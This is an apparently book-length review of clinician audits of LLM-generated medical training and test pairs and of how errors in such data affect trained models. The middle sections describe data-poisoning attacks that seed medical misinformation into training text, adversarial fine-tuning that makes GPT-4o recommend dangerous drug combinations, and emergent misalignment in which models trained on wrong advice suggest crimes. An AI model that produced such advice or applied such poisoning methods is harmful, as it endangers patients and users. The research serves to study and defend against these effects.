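*Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models* (Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few audits of pairs that developers trained on. At University Hospital Essen, the researchers split 400,000 German clinical documents into passages of up to 450 characters. SauerkrautLM-SOLAR-Instruct, a small model with 10.7 billion parameters, wrote five questions with answers for each passage. A program then discarded output in the wrong format, such as questions without a question mark, which cut the set from 15.8 million pairs to 11.0 million. The program did not check medical content.

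A physician compared a random sample of 200 training pairs with their passages. In 36 pairs (18%), the passage did not contain an answer to the question. Another 12 pairs (6%) had factual errors or medically invalid reasoning. The other 152 (76%) were sound.

The quota of five questions probably explains some of the 36 unsupported pairs, because the passages averaged only about three sentences. The 6% may be too low an estimate of the share of medically false pairs. The three groups add up to 200, so the physician must have put each pair in only one group, and a pair that was both unsupported and false could have been counted among the 36.

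A different 200 pairs would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the luck of the draw matters: if auditors repeated the exercise many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval suits audits because it still works when faults are rare. For an observed share p in a sample of n pairs, its limits are

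[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the 36 pairs with no answer in the passage, p = 0.18 and n = 200, so the limits are (0.1896 ± 0.0541) / 1.0192, or 13.3% and 23.9%. For the 12 pairs with false or invalid medicine, the limits are (0.0696 ± 0.0343) / 1.0192, or 3.5% and 10.2%. Arzideh and colleagues used 8.8 million pairs for training, so probably between 300,000 and 900,000 of them contained false or invalid medicine.

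The width of the interval depends on how many pairs the physician reads, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. Reading 800 pairs instead of 200 would roughly halve it. If the physician finds no faults in 200 pairs, the upper limit is still 1.9%. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for errors the physician overlooked. With only one reviewer, it is also impossible to calculate kappa, which would measure how far another physician agreed.

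The search model improved despite the faults. The model converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Arzideh and colleagues measured it by mAP@100, which is higher when the right passages appear near the top of the first 100 results. Training raised this score from 0.14 to 0.27.

This result provides only limited reassurance about medical chatbots. Arzideh and colleagues trained the search model on the questions and passages without the answers, so a wrong dose in an answer could not affect it. The training data did include questions that their passages did not answer, which could have taught the model false matches. The test questions also came from the same generator, so some of the model's improvement may have come from learning the generator's style. When the researchers limited the search to a single patient's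 documents, training barely changed the quality of the final answers, whose similarity score against the reference answers rose from 0.778 to 0.781.

### Reviewing a whole training set

Ding and colleagues reviewed the full dataset for SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, instead of a sample. The dataset consists of multiple-choice questions, each with an answer and written reasoning. A language model, which the paper does not name, generated and expanded them from public medical material. Over two months, 160 physicians from 14 specialties reviewed 362,130 candidates and kept 311,088, removing 14%.

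Yet the paper gives the share removed as 3%, with 81% of items unchanged and 16% revised. The 3% was probably calculated from a third total, the 320,710 items reported in the methods section. Removing 3% of those leaves 311,089, one more than the number kept. If so, 41,420 candidates (11%) were dropped at an earlier stage, and the 3% refers only to the roughly 9,600 removed after that. Ding and colleagues don't state this or say what was wrong with the first 41,420.

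The 3% and 14% figures are not error rates. Physicians were instructed to discard an item if its marked answer was wrong, if several options were correct, or if the question was invalid, and to rewrite any other item that fell short of full marks. A revision could therefore correct either a false statement in the reasoning or clumsy wording. The paper also reports that only 0.44% of items scored 0 for medical accuracy, but this figure may mostly describe the items that were kept, since physicians were supposed to remove those with a wrong answer.

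About 94% of items scored 1 for the structure of their reasoning and for completeness, which is full marks because the detailed rubric has no score of 2 for these two criteria. Ding and colleagues treat these scores as a weakness, since their scale runs from 0 to 2.

Physician review of every item doesn't make a dataset free of errors. At least two clinicians approved each item that was kept, which comes to an average of about 3,900 approvals per physician in two months, not counting rejected items. First- and second-year residents made up 47% of the physicians. The quality rules also accepted batches in which up to 5% of the items didn't qualify.

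### Audits of test items

Most of the other audits cover pairs meant for testing models. In *MedMosaic*, Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write 46,701 question-answer pairs about medical audio, such as coughs, heart sounds and consultations. Two healthcare professionals reviewed a stratified sample of 145 pairs. They accepted 72.4%, asked for minor revisions to 22.8% and rejected 4.8%.

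The 4.8% figure represents only seven pairs, with a Wilson interval from 2.4% to 9.6%. Some of the reasons for rejection had little to do with medical accuracy, such as two wrong options with the same wording. The two reviewers read different pairs, which let them cover twice as many but makes it impossible to calculate their agreement.

Cahoon and colleagues had two physicians read every question-answer pair that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from the records of Stanford hospital patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. Of 750 pairs, 675 received complete reviews, and 508 of those are in the final BRIE set. The other 25% of reviewed pairs were cut, mostly for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The physicians judged 16.3% of the questions clinically irrelevant, 8.0% of the answers inconsistent with the patient's chart, and 10.2% of the answers incomplete.

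The rule for keeping an answer was lenient, since only one of the two reviewers had to find nothing missing, invented or irrelevant. The physicians disagreed about consistency with the chart on 41 pairs and about completeness on 116. Reviewers seem to agree much more easily on whether a statement contradicts a record than on what an answer should have included. Cahoon and colleagues looked at 50 pairs with disagreements and found that most reflected differences in how much detail each physician preferred.

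The number of pairs in BRIE can overstate how much evidence there is, because the 675 pairs come from only 68 patients, about ten each. If one patient's record is confusing, several of that patient's pairs may be wrong for the same reason. The ordinary formula for a confidence interval treats every pair as independent, so here it would give an interval that is too narrow.

The ClinIQLink reviewers found more faults than either of these teams. They classed 1,090 of the 5,543 pairs (19.7%, interval 18.6% to 20.7%) as hallucinated, using a very broad definition that covers false content, irrelevant content and any departure from the instructions. They also gave 98.8% of the pairs the top score for relevance to medical practice, so a developer who only skims the data could miss faulty pairs that look entirely suitable.

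### Average scores can hide errors

Some clinicians rate generated text on a scale instead of counting errors. In the Mayo Clinic study by Haider and colleagues, four models from 2024 and early 2025 (ChatGPT 4.5, ChatGPT 4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each wrote ten plastic surgery consultations from a short prompt. Three clinically trained reviewers, who didn't know which model wrote each transcript, scored them from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including medical accuracy and empathy.

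Average scores were generally above 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got a perfect 5 for medical accuracy. Scores this close to the maximum don't distinguish the models well, and they don't give an error rate. Even if a perfect score meant that a transcript had no errors, finding none in ten transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to 28% by the Wilson formula. All 40 patients were also women between 25 and 65, a fault in the set as a whole that the criteria didn't cover.

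In *Quality Assessment of Large Language Model–Generated Medical Dialogue for Clinical Vignettes*, Yanagita, Yokokawa and colleagues (2025) had three internists rate 47 Japanese dialogues written by GPT-4o, each about a different disease. The physician's statements averaged 5.6 out of 7 for medical accuracy, but this score did not reveal specific omissions and errors. A checklist showed that none of the dialogues covered the course of treatment and only 15 included physical findings. A discussion of the lower-rated dialogues also identified a physician who promised to cure an incurable disease, and diagnoses that relied on tests nobody had mentioned.

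### The rates side by side

The table includes the small StethoLM review of pairs about body sounds, described earlier. Dates are those of publication.

| Audit | Generator | Date | Reviewers | What counted as a fault | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arzideh and colleagues | SauerkrautLM-SOLAR-Instruct | 2026 | One physician | No answer in the passage; false or invalid medicine | 18% and 6% of 200 | Training |
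| Wang and colleagues | Models such as GPT-4o | 2026 | One researcher with clinical training | Content the labels don't support | 20% of 70 | Training |
| Ding and colleagues | Not named | 2026 | 160 physicians, at least two per item kept | Wrong answer, several right answers or invalid question | 3% removed and 16% revised, after earlier cuts | Training |
| *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* | Llama-70B-Instruct | 2026 | Medically trained reviewers, two for 45% of pairs | False, unsupported, irrelevant or off-instruction content | 19.7% of 5,543 | Testing |
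| Cahoon and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2026 | 15 physicians, two per pair | Answer inconsistent with the chart | 8.0% of 675 | Testing |
| Rajgarhia and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | Two professionals, one per pair | Any fault serious enough to reject the pair | 4.8% of 145, with another 22.8% revised | Testing |
| Haider and colleagues | Four models from 2024 and early 2025 | 2025 | Three clinically trained reviewers | None; scores from 1 to 5 | No error rate | Education and research |

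An average of these rates would be meaningless, because they measure different things. In ClinIQLink, a true warning is a fault if the source passage doesn't contain it, but in SafeMed-R1 it isn't necessarily one. Some teams counted errors before filtering and others after. The generators range from a small German model to a commercial one from Google, and the sources from a textbook paragraph to hundreds of hospital notes. Weighting by size wouldn't help, since SafeMed-R1 has over 300,000 items and would dominate the average.

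The error rate depends on what counts as an error, even with a single generator in a single hospital. Arzideh and colleagues asked four people to clean a separate set of test pairs from the same German model by removing wrong answers and questions a clinician wouldn't ask, such as a patient's date of birth. Two physicians removed 36% and 27% of the pairs, and two students removed 51% and 48%. The audit of 200 pairs had found 24% faulty.

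The table doesn't show whether newer generators make fewer errors either. The newest generator in it, Gemini 3 Flash, has an error rate of 4.8%, and the interval around that rate overlaps with the interval around the German model's 6%. Clinicians don't seem to have audited pairs by later models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol yet. Singh and colleagues collected pairs from both, but no clinician counted the errors. A developer who uses a 2026 model would learn more from auditing 200 of its pairs than from any rate in the table.

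### What review costs and what reviewers miss

An audit of that size is cheap. The ClinIQLink reviewers took about two minutes per judgement, or $0.68 a pair at the paper's assumed wage of $20 an hour. At that speed, two people could each review 200 pairs in about seven hours. Reading all 11 million German pairs once would take about 376,000 hours and cost about $7.5 million at that wage, though physicians usually earn much more.

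Stricter review costs more. For RealMedQA, a 2024 dataset that the ClinIQLink paper discusses, experts reviewed each pair in three rounds, at a cost of about $9 per pair. The clinicians accepted 19% of 1,200 generated pairs and rejected the rest because the question was implausible or the answer didn't address it. Long texts take even more time to review. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study by UMass Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary.

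Clinicians also miss errors. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians noticed none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher. The study used simulated patient encounters, and an auditor with a source passage and a rubric should do better. The result is still a reason for caution about datasets that rely heavily on junior reviewers, as SafeMed-R1 does.

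Training in the use of AI may not solve this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose advice to one group contained deliberate errors. According to Ashoo, that group scored 76%, while the group with error-free advice scored 90%. The trial measured diagnosis rather than auditing, but an auditor who sees a fluent wrong answer is in a similar position. Auditors could write down their own answer before reading the generated one, though this would take longer.

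Reviewers who notice the same problem may classify it differently. The literature review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reports that experts in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed only moderately on the type of a hallucination and on how dangerous it was. Rates for a single type of error, or for dangerous errors alone, are therefore less certain than an overall count.

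An audit's error rate is too low if reviewers miss errors and too high if they flag sound pairs. In the MedFact test described earlier, medical professionals located about two-thirds of the errors. If the physician in Essen was about as good, the 12 faulty pairs found among 200 suggest a true rate of about 9%, not 6%. To correct for either kind of mistake, auditors need to know how often their reviewers are wrong, which they can test by planting known errors in the sample.

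## What errors in the training data do to the trained model

Errors in the training pairs can harm a medical model in three ways. The model may repeat an error, for example by telling a parent to give a 12 kg toddler an incorrect dose of 315 mg of fever medicine because a training pair contained that dose. It may also become less accurate on medical questions that the faulty pairs didn't cover. Finally, its behavior may get worse on questions unrelated to medicine. Researchers call this third effect emergent misalignment.

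### Repeating errors from the training data

The most direct evidence that a model learns errors from the model that wrote its training data comes from outside medicine. Hosen (2025) trained a model to advise students on studying abroad in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*. A program filled question templates with random countries, degrees and sources of funding. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a weak model by current standards, wrote the answers. Hosen's scripts checked the format and looked for duplicates, but nothing checked the facts.

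Hosen fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 2,274 of these conversations and compared it with the untuned version on 50 new questions. A Claude model, which wasn't told which version wrote each answer, preferred the untuned model on 23 questions and the tuned one on 9. Hosen then took the most sensitive questions on which the judge had scored the two models' accuracy differently and checked the disputed claims against official sources. In four cases, only the tuned model confidently stated something false.

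All four kinds of error also appear in the training data. The clearest match is about health cover in Australia. The tuned model wrote that international students can join Medicare, the public insurance scheme, after six months, and a training answer stated that they may be eligible after 12 months. They are generally not eligible at all, and must hold private cover as a condition of their visa. The model seems to have learned the false premise that students become eligible after a waiting period, but not the 12-month figure.

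The other matches are looser. The tuned model explained how to apply for a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which has no such program, and the training data contained similar answers about other universities. The model also falsely claimed that Harvard Medical School requires the GRE, a general admissions test. The closest match in the training data was a set of invented entry requirements for a data science degree that the school doesn't offer.

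In a random sample of 40 training answers, a language model found clear errors in 11 (27.5%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 43%), or 16 if less certain cases count. But Hosen did not train a second model on corrected answers, so the study can't show how much of the harm came from these errors. Fine-tuning can also make a model hallucinate more if it had not already learned the facts in the training data, a finding Hosen cites from Gekhman and colleagues. Hosen proposes checking whether the tuned model is less reliable only on questions where the related training answers are wrong.

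The usual automatic scores would have hidden the problem. The tuned model's BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer, rose from 0.098 to 0.161. But Gemini had written the reference answers too, so the score rewarded the tuned model for sounding like Gemini. Testing a model on held-out generated medical pairs could hide errors in the same way, because a model that repeats the generator's errors will score well.

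### Wider losses of accuracy

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested how many wrong answers a model can tolerate in its training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers in each set wrong. The errors were obvious in some runs and subtle in others, except in coding, where they were always obvious. A language model then graded each tuned model's answers to new questions in the same domain.

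These health results are counts of answers per 100 questions. The paper has only 50 graded answers for each model trained on subtle errors, so those counts are doubled.

| Wrong answers in training | Excellent (obvious errors) | Dangerous (obvious errors) | Excellent (subtle errors) | Dangerous (subtle errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 92 | 0 | 92 | 0 |
| 10% | 42 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| 25% | 44 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
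| 50% | 32 | 7 | 40 | 0 |
| 75% | 14 | 51 | 24 | 20 |
| 90% | 8 | 71 | 8 | 78 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that performance degrades "dramatically" when even 10% to 25% of the training data is incorrect, but elsewhere in the paper they call the effect insignificant. At 10%, the share of excellent answers fell by about half, though every answer that lost the top grade was still good, and none was dangerous.

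It's also doubtful that the errors caused the fall at 10%, because the model trained on 10% wrong answers should then have done clearly better than the one trained on 25%, and it didn't. A more likely cause is fine-tuning itself, which may have taught GPT-4o to write shorter or plainer answers. Fine-tuning a model on correct answers alone would have settled the question, but Ouyang and colleagues never did this. The point labeled 100% correct in their graphs is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

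Finance and law show the same pattern. When 10% of the training answers were obviously wrong, excellent answers fell from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law, and nearly all the rest were good. In coding, excellent answers fell only from 24 to 20. The study is therefore good evidence that a health model becomes dangerous when three-quarters of its training answers are wrong, but weak evidence of harm when 10% are.

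A far smaller share of false text can do measurable harm if it is concentrated on one subject. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, trained models from scratch on The Pile, a large public collection of text, after replacing a small part of it with deliberate medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens made a model more likely to produce harmful medical content. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the details of one experiment, in which 2,000 false articles about vaccines, about one million tokens out of 100 billion, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

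That effect is small and not very certain. In a summary for physicians, Carew gives a P value of 0.038, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. Carew also notes that the researchers tested only one training dataset. The damage may be wider, since TechSpot reports that the poisoned models produced more harmful content even on medical subjects that the misinformation didn't target.

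The 0.001% figure shouldn't be applied directly to question-answer pairs, because it is a share of all the text in the collection. Most of that text has nothing to do with vaccines, so the false share of the text about vaccines was much higher. The error rate among pairs about a particular drug or disease is probably more useful to a developer of medical pairs. Suppose a set of 10,000 pairs has three on the toddler's fever medicine, and two of them give the wrong dose of 315 mg. The error rate for the whole set is 0.02%, but most of what the model learns about that dose is wrong.

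The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, these included MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, and PubMedQA, which uses research abstracts. The researchers found the harm by reading hundreds of passages the models wrote. But the models had only 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters. Models that small probably score not far above chance on medical exams, so their scores had little room to fall.

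Larger models show much the same pattern after fine-tuning. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on either sound or deliberately harmful answers about patients in a hospital database. Vaccination was recommended for 99.5% of patients after training on sound answers and 20.4% after training on harmful ones. For a dangerous drug combination, the figures were 0.5% and 60.2%. Yet the two versions trained on drug advice scored 80.8% and 80.2% on MedQA. Across nine comparisons on three medical tests, the largest drop was 6.5 points, and three scores rose slightly.

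Yang and colleagues also varied the share of harmful examples and found that bad recommendations became more common as that share grew. As a control, they fine-tuned a model on sound answers, which Ouyang and colleagues did not do. Their results are strong evidence that a model can score well on exams and still give dangerous advice on the subjects where its training data was wrong.

### Emergent misalignment from wrong health advice

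In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with hidden security flaws and found that it started giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. To test whether bad advice has the same effect, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions and three kinds of answer: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling a person never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones contained more technical detail and were harder to spot.

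They fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each kind of answer and asked each model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. Training on wrong answers caused emergent misalignment, as did training on wrong advice about law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. The models trained on correct answers showed none. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on wrong car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. On average, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

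To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

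Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character, including bad ones, from its original training text. If it is then trained only on harmful answers, becoming more like a harmful character makes all of those answers more probable, which is an easy way to lower the training loss. But that character also does other things, such as recommending crime.

The share of wrong answers also matters. Wang and colleagues varied the share of subtly wrong answers in a set of 6,000 health answers. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong, compared with 75% for insecure code. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5% wrong answers, when the misalignment score was still zero. That could be a useful early warning, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves worse at 5%.

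Some of the misalignment at 25% may just be bad health advice, since ten of the 44 test questions are about health, including one from a user with a hangover. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts an answer only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data. This would exclude a dangerous hangover cure from a model trained on bad health advice.

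Ouyang and colleagues also looked for emergent misalignment, and found it only at higher shares of wrong answers. When 90% of the finance answers were subtly wrong, 38.9% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were harmful. This fell to 5.0% when 75% were wrong, and to zero at 50% or less. Their health results are unusable because the table repeats the finance figures exactly. Both teams used GPT-4o and 6,000 examples, so no single threshold seems to hold for every subject and test.

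Emergent misalignment is also fairly easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. They suggest that developers take particular care to verify the data they use near the end of training.

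### Which bad examples matter most

If some bad examples do much more damage than others, a developer could look for those first. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, using OpenAI's datasets of bad advice on cars, careers and education, but not the health set. Most of their experiments used OLMo 3 7B, a small open model.

They estimated how much each training example m contributed to misaligned answers with an influence function:

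influence of m = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₘ

Here −∇ℓₘ is the direction in which training on example m moves the model's weights, and ∇φ is the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. The closer the two directions are, the higher the influence. H⁻¹ adjusts for how much a change in each direction would raise the loss on the rest of the dataset. Computing H⁻¹ exactly would take too long for a model as large as a language model, so Paulo and colleagues approximated it.

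The researchers then checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining the model, with 12 runs for each test. A model trained on all the bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% reduced the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% increased it to almost 55%.

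The examples differ, but removing the worst fifth still left a badly misaligned model. Even a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, caused roughly as much misalignment as the full set. The training data contained no good examples, so this doesn't mean that 295 bad pairs would spoil a dataset of thousands of good ones.

It's hard to pick out the influential examples by reading them. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text, had no significant effect. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to be more influential, but the correlation was only moderate. This fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that subtly wrong advice does slightly more harm, though OpenAI compared whole datasets on a different model.

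The ranking of question-answer pairs by how much damage they do also depends on the model. For car advice, the correlation between two models' rankings was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and education advice it was sometimes negative. Between two training runs of the same model, it was 0.75 to 0.85. A list of the most damaging pairs for one model is therefore a poor guide for another. Deleting such pairs may not be the best response either. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) found that replacing bad medical advice with correct answers reduced misalignment more than deleting it.

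### Whether accidental errors have the same effects

The experiments on emergent misalignment used answers that a model had written to be bad. Those answers share many features, such as playing down symptoms or advising against seeing a doctor. Accidental errors are more varied. A swapped digit can make a dose too low or too high, and most of the surrounding pairs are correct. No single persona would make all of these errors more likely, so if OpenAI's explanation is right, they should cause much less emergent misalignment.

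Correct pairs can also reduce the effect of a wrong one. Suppose 19 pairs give the toddler's dose as 180 mg and one gives it as 315 mg. A model that fitted these pairs perfectly would assign a 95% probability to 180 mg and 5% to 315 mg. If it always gave its most probable answer, it would never give 315 mg. If it chose answers at random according to their probabilities, as many chatbots do to some extent, it would give 315 mg about one time in 20.

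This protection fails when a fact appears in only one or two pairs, as it may for a rare disease. Apartsin and Aperstein warn that generators are also least reliable on rare conditions, because they were trained on the fewest examples of them. Accidental errors can also be consistent. A generator that has learned an outdated blood pressure threshold may use it in every pair on the subject, leaving no correct pairs to offset the wrong ones.

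Wang and colleagues ran one of the few tests with naturally occurring mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written data, including 5,039 low-quality answers to math questions and 6,000 pieces of code with real security flaws. Some models gave misaligned answers, but mainly when they had also become incoherent, and models trained on good human data behaved similarly. With the incoherent models excluded, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. The toxic persona feature was not very active either.

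This finding is reassuring about emergent misalignment, though none of the faulty datasets consisted of wrong medical answers. The team measured misalignment but did not test whether the models repeated the mistakes in their training data.

Errors in training data appear less harmful in research on mathematical reasoning. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained only on 25,778 worked solutions with wrong final answers improved almost as much as models trained on 22,222 correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that solutions written by a stronger model can be better training data than human-written ones, even when the final answers are wrong. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on a 2025 math contest, and one trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3%. That is a difference of two questions out of 30,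 and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the digits inside worked solutions. The model still learned well, but it did worse when they removed or shuffled the steps. A solution with a wrong answer can still show how to break down a problem and check each step, and the wrong answer never comes up in the test because the test contains new problems. These results probably don't carry over to medical facts, because in a question-answer pair about a toddler's fever medicine, the digits are what the model needs to learn.

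Models trained on ordinary generated medical data often do fairly well. Li and colleagues found that training on their generated pairs led to higher benchmark scores than training on the original human-curated sets, perhaps because the generated answers included explanations. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), fine-tuning a Llama model on generated clinical data changed its medical test scores only modestly, and its medical genetics score fell from 90% to 89%. But both results rely on benchmarks, and benchmark scores barely changed even when researchers deliberately poisoned the training data. The German hospital search model also improved despite its faulty pairs, but its training did not use the answers.

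In *RadAnnotate* (2026), a system that labels findings in radiology reports, adding 30% generated reports to the real ones slightly lowered performance on three of four kinds of label and slightly raised it on the fourth, which covers uncertain findings. The losses could have come from factual errors in the generated reports or from a difference in writing style.

Hosen's study is therefore the best evidence here that accidental errors harm a model, but its training data was unusually bad. At least 27.5% of the sampled answers contained an error, whereas 6% of the German pairs contained false or invalid medical information. Nobody seems to have measured the harm at the lower rate. To measure it, clinicians could find and correct the errors in an ordinary set of generated pairs. A developer could then train one model on the original pairs and another on the corrected ones, and test both on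 real patients' questions, including questions about the facts that had been wrong. Apartsin and Aperstein call training on generated data and testing on real data the most trustworthy approach, but found that few studies do it. The same experiment could cover omissions, which none of the studies above tested separately. A model trained on answers that leave out the four-dose limit might also leave it out.

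## Checking doses, values and patient details field by field

A program can check a dose or a patient's weight with little built-in medical knowledge, as long as it has a stored value to compare with. Parameter mismatches are therefore among the easiest errors to look for, and most of the work needs only ordinary code. The checks still miss many errors, usually because the program parses the text incorrectly or because no rule connects one value to another.

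### The basic comparison

Field comparison needs a record of what the pair should contain, such as the parameters in the developer's instructions or the values in a patient's chart. The program then takes five steps with each question-answer pair:

1. It extracts each parameter along with what it describes. "Give 180 mg" becomes a drug, an attribute (the dose), a number and a unit.
2. It normalizes names and units, so that paracetamol and acetaminophen count as the same drug and 0.18 g becomes 180 mg.
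3. It matches each parameter to the stored field that describes the same thing.
4. It compares the two. A drug name, a sex or a side of the body has to agree exactly, but a number can differ by a small tolerance.
5. It flags the pair if a value disagrees or a required field is missing.

For a relative tolerance t, an extracted value v agrees with a stored value s if

|v − s| ≤ t × |s|

With a tolerance of 5%, the program accepts any dose from 171 to 189 mg when the stored dose is 180 mg, so it doesn't flag harmless rounding.

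Comparing single fields isn't enough when one value depends on another. In the leaflet example, the dose is 15 mg/kg, and the generator writes 21 kg instead of 12 kg in the question but leaves the answer at 180 mg, which is the dose for 12 kg.

| Check | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer against the stored answer | 180 mg and 180 mg | Pass |
| Weight in the question against the stored weight | 21 kg and 12 kg | Flag |
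| Answer against the recomputed dose | 180 mg and 21 × 15 = 315 mg | Flag |
| Weight against a plausible range for children | 21 kg | Pass |

A developer who stored only the final answer can't run the second check, and the first check passes the pair. Recomputing the dose still works, because it uses the weight in the question and the dosing rule in the leaflet. It can't replace field comparison, though, because it misses a wrong weight in the question when the answer gives the correct dose for that weight.

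The formula in the code also has to include every condition in the source. If a leaflet caps a single dose at 1,000 mg, a program that has only the 15 mg/kg rule will calculate 1,350 mg for a 90 kg adult and flag the correct answer, 1,000 mg, as an error.

The range check in the table misses the error because 21 kg is a normal weight for a six-year-old. A narrower range for toddlers would flag it. *Patient-Zero*, a system that generates patient records, uses similarly narrow ranges. Its rules compare a laboratory value with the range expected for the patient's disease and its severity, so a low hemoglobin passes in a patient with anemia. Other rules recompute body mass index from height and weight, and check that symptoms start before diagnosis and diagnosis comes before treatment.

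### One score for a whole record

Some developers combine the results for all the fields into a single number. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, had a language model turn the records of 1,190 heart patients into short clinical reports, then check and correct them. The model next extracted the values from each report, and the team compared them with the original record:

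consistency score = (matching fields / all fields) × 100

The mean score was 94.61%. Of the reports, 539 had a perfect score and only 55 scored below 90%. Maliha and Kabir take these results as a sign of high fidelity.

But each record has 11 fields, so a report with one wrong field scores 90.9% and passes the 90% threshold. At least one field was mismatched in 651 reports (55%), though some of these mismatches were probably extraction errors rather than errors in the reports. Of the 651, 596 had one wrong field, which is half of all the reports. The mean score matches exactly if the other 55 had two wrong fields each.

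In longer records, each field counts for less of the score, so a serious error is more likely to pass. A question-answer pair with one wrong field out of 14 scores 92.9% and passes, even if that field is the dose. A pair of the same length with two trivial mismatches, such as the patient's occupation and home town, scores 85.7% and fails. A developer should reject any pair with a mismatch in a critical field, such as the drug, dose, unit, weight or an allergy, and use the score only for the other fields.

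Maliha and Kabir also count two numbers as matching if they differ by less than 0.5, whatever the field. This tolerance is strict for cholesterol, which is usually in the hundreds, but loose for ST depression, a heart-tracing measurement that is often only a millimeter or two. For example, ST depressions of 1.0 mm and 1.4 mm count as the same.

Extracting values from the text can also miss an error in the words around a number. One of the published reports describes "chest pain classified as type 4, indicative of typical angina", but the fourth category on Maliha and Kabir's own list is "asymptomatic". An extractor that checks only the 4 will record a match.

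### Rules for numbers, time and negation

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation*, from December 2025, describes a system that checks hospital summaries against patient records without using a language model as the verifier. It splits both texts into small facts, each with an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, and maps the names to standard medical vocabularies. It then pairs each fact in the summary with the most similar fact in the record and applies a series of rules.

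- The numerical rule flags value mismatches, such as a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL in the summary and 2.1 in the record, and mismatched units.
- The temporal rule flags events in the wrong order, such as a fever that ends before discharge in the summary but persists until discharge in the record.
- The negation rule looks for words such as "no", "denies" and "ruled out", and flags a fact that one text affirms and the other denies.

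One further rule flags a missing treatment that a diagnosis normally requires, and another flags patient states that can't occur together, such as being on a breathing tube while breathing room air unaided.

The developers tested the system on 3,786 facts from 104 summaries and report a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82 for recognizing facts that the record supports. Its performance at detecting errors can be calculated from the published counts. The system caught 656 of 944 unsupported facts (69.5%). It also flagged about 502 of 2,842 supported facts (17.7%), so 43% of its flags were wrong. Clinicians had reviewed the extracted facts beforehand, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

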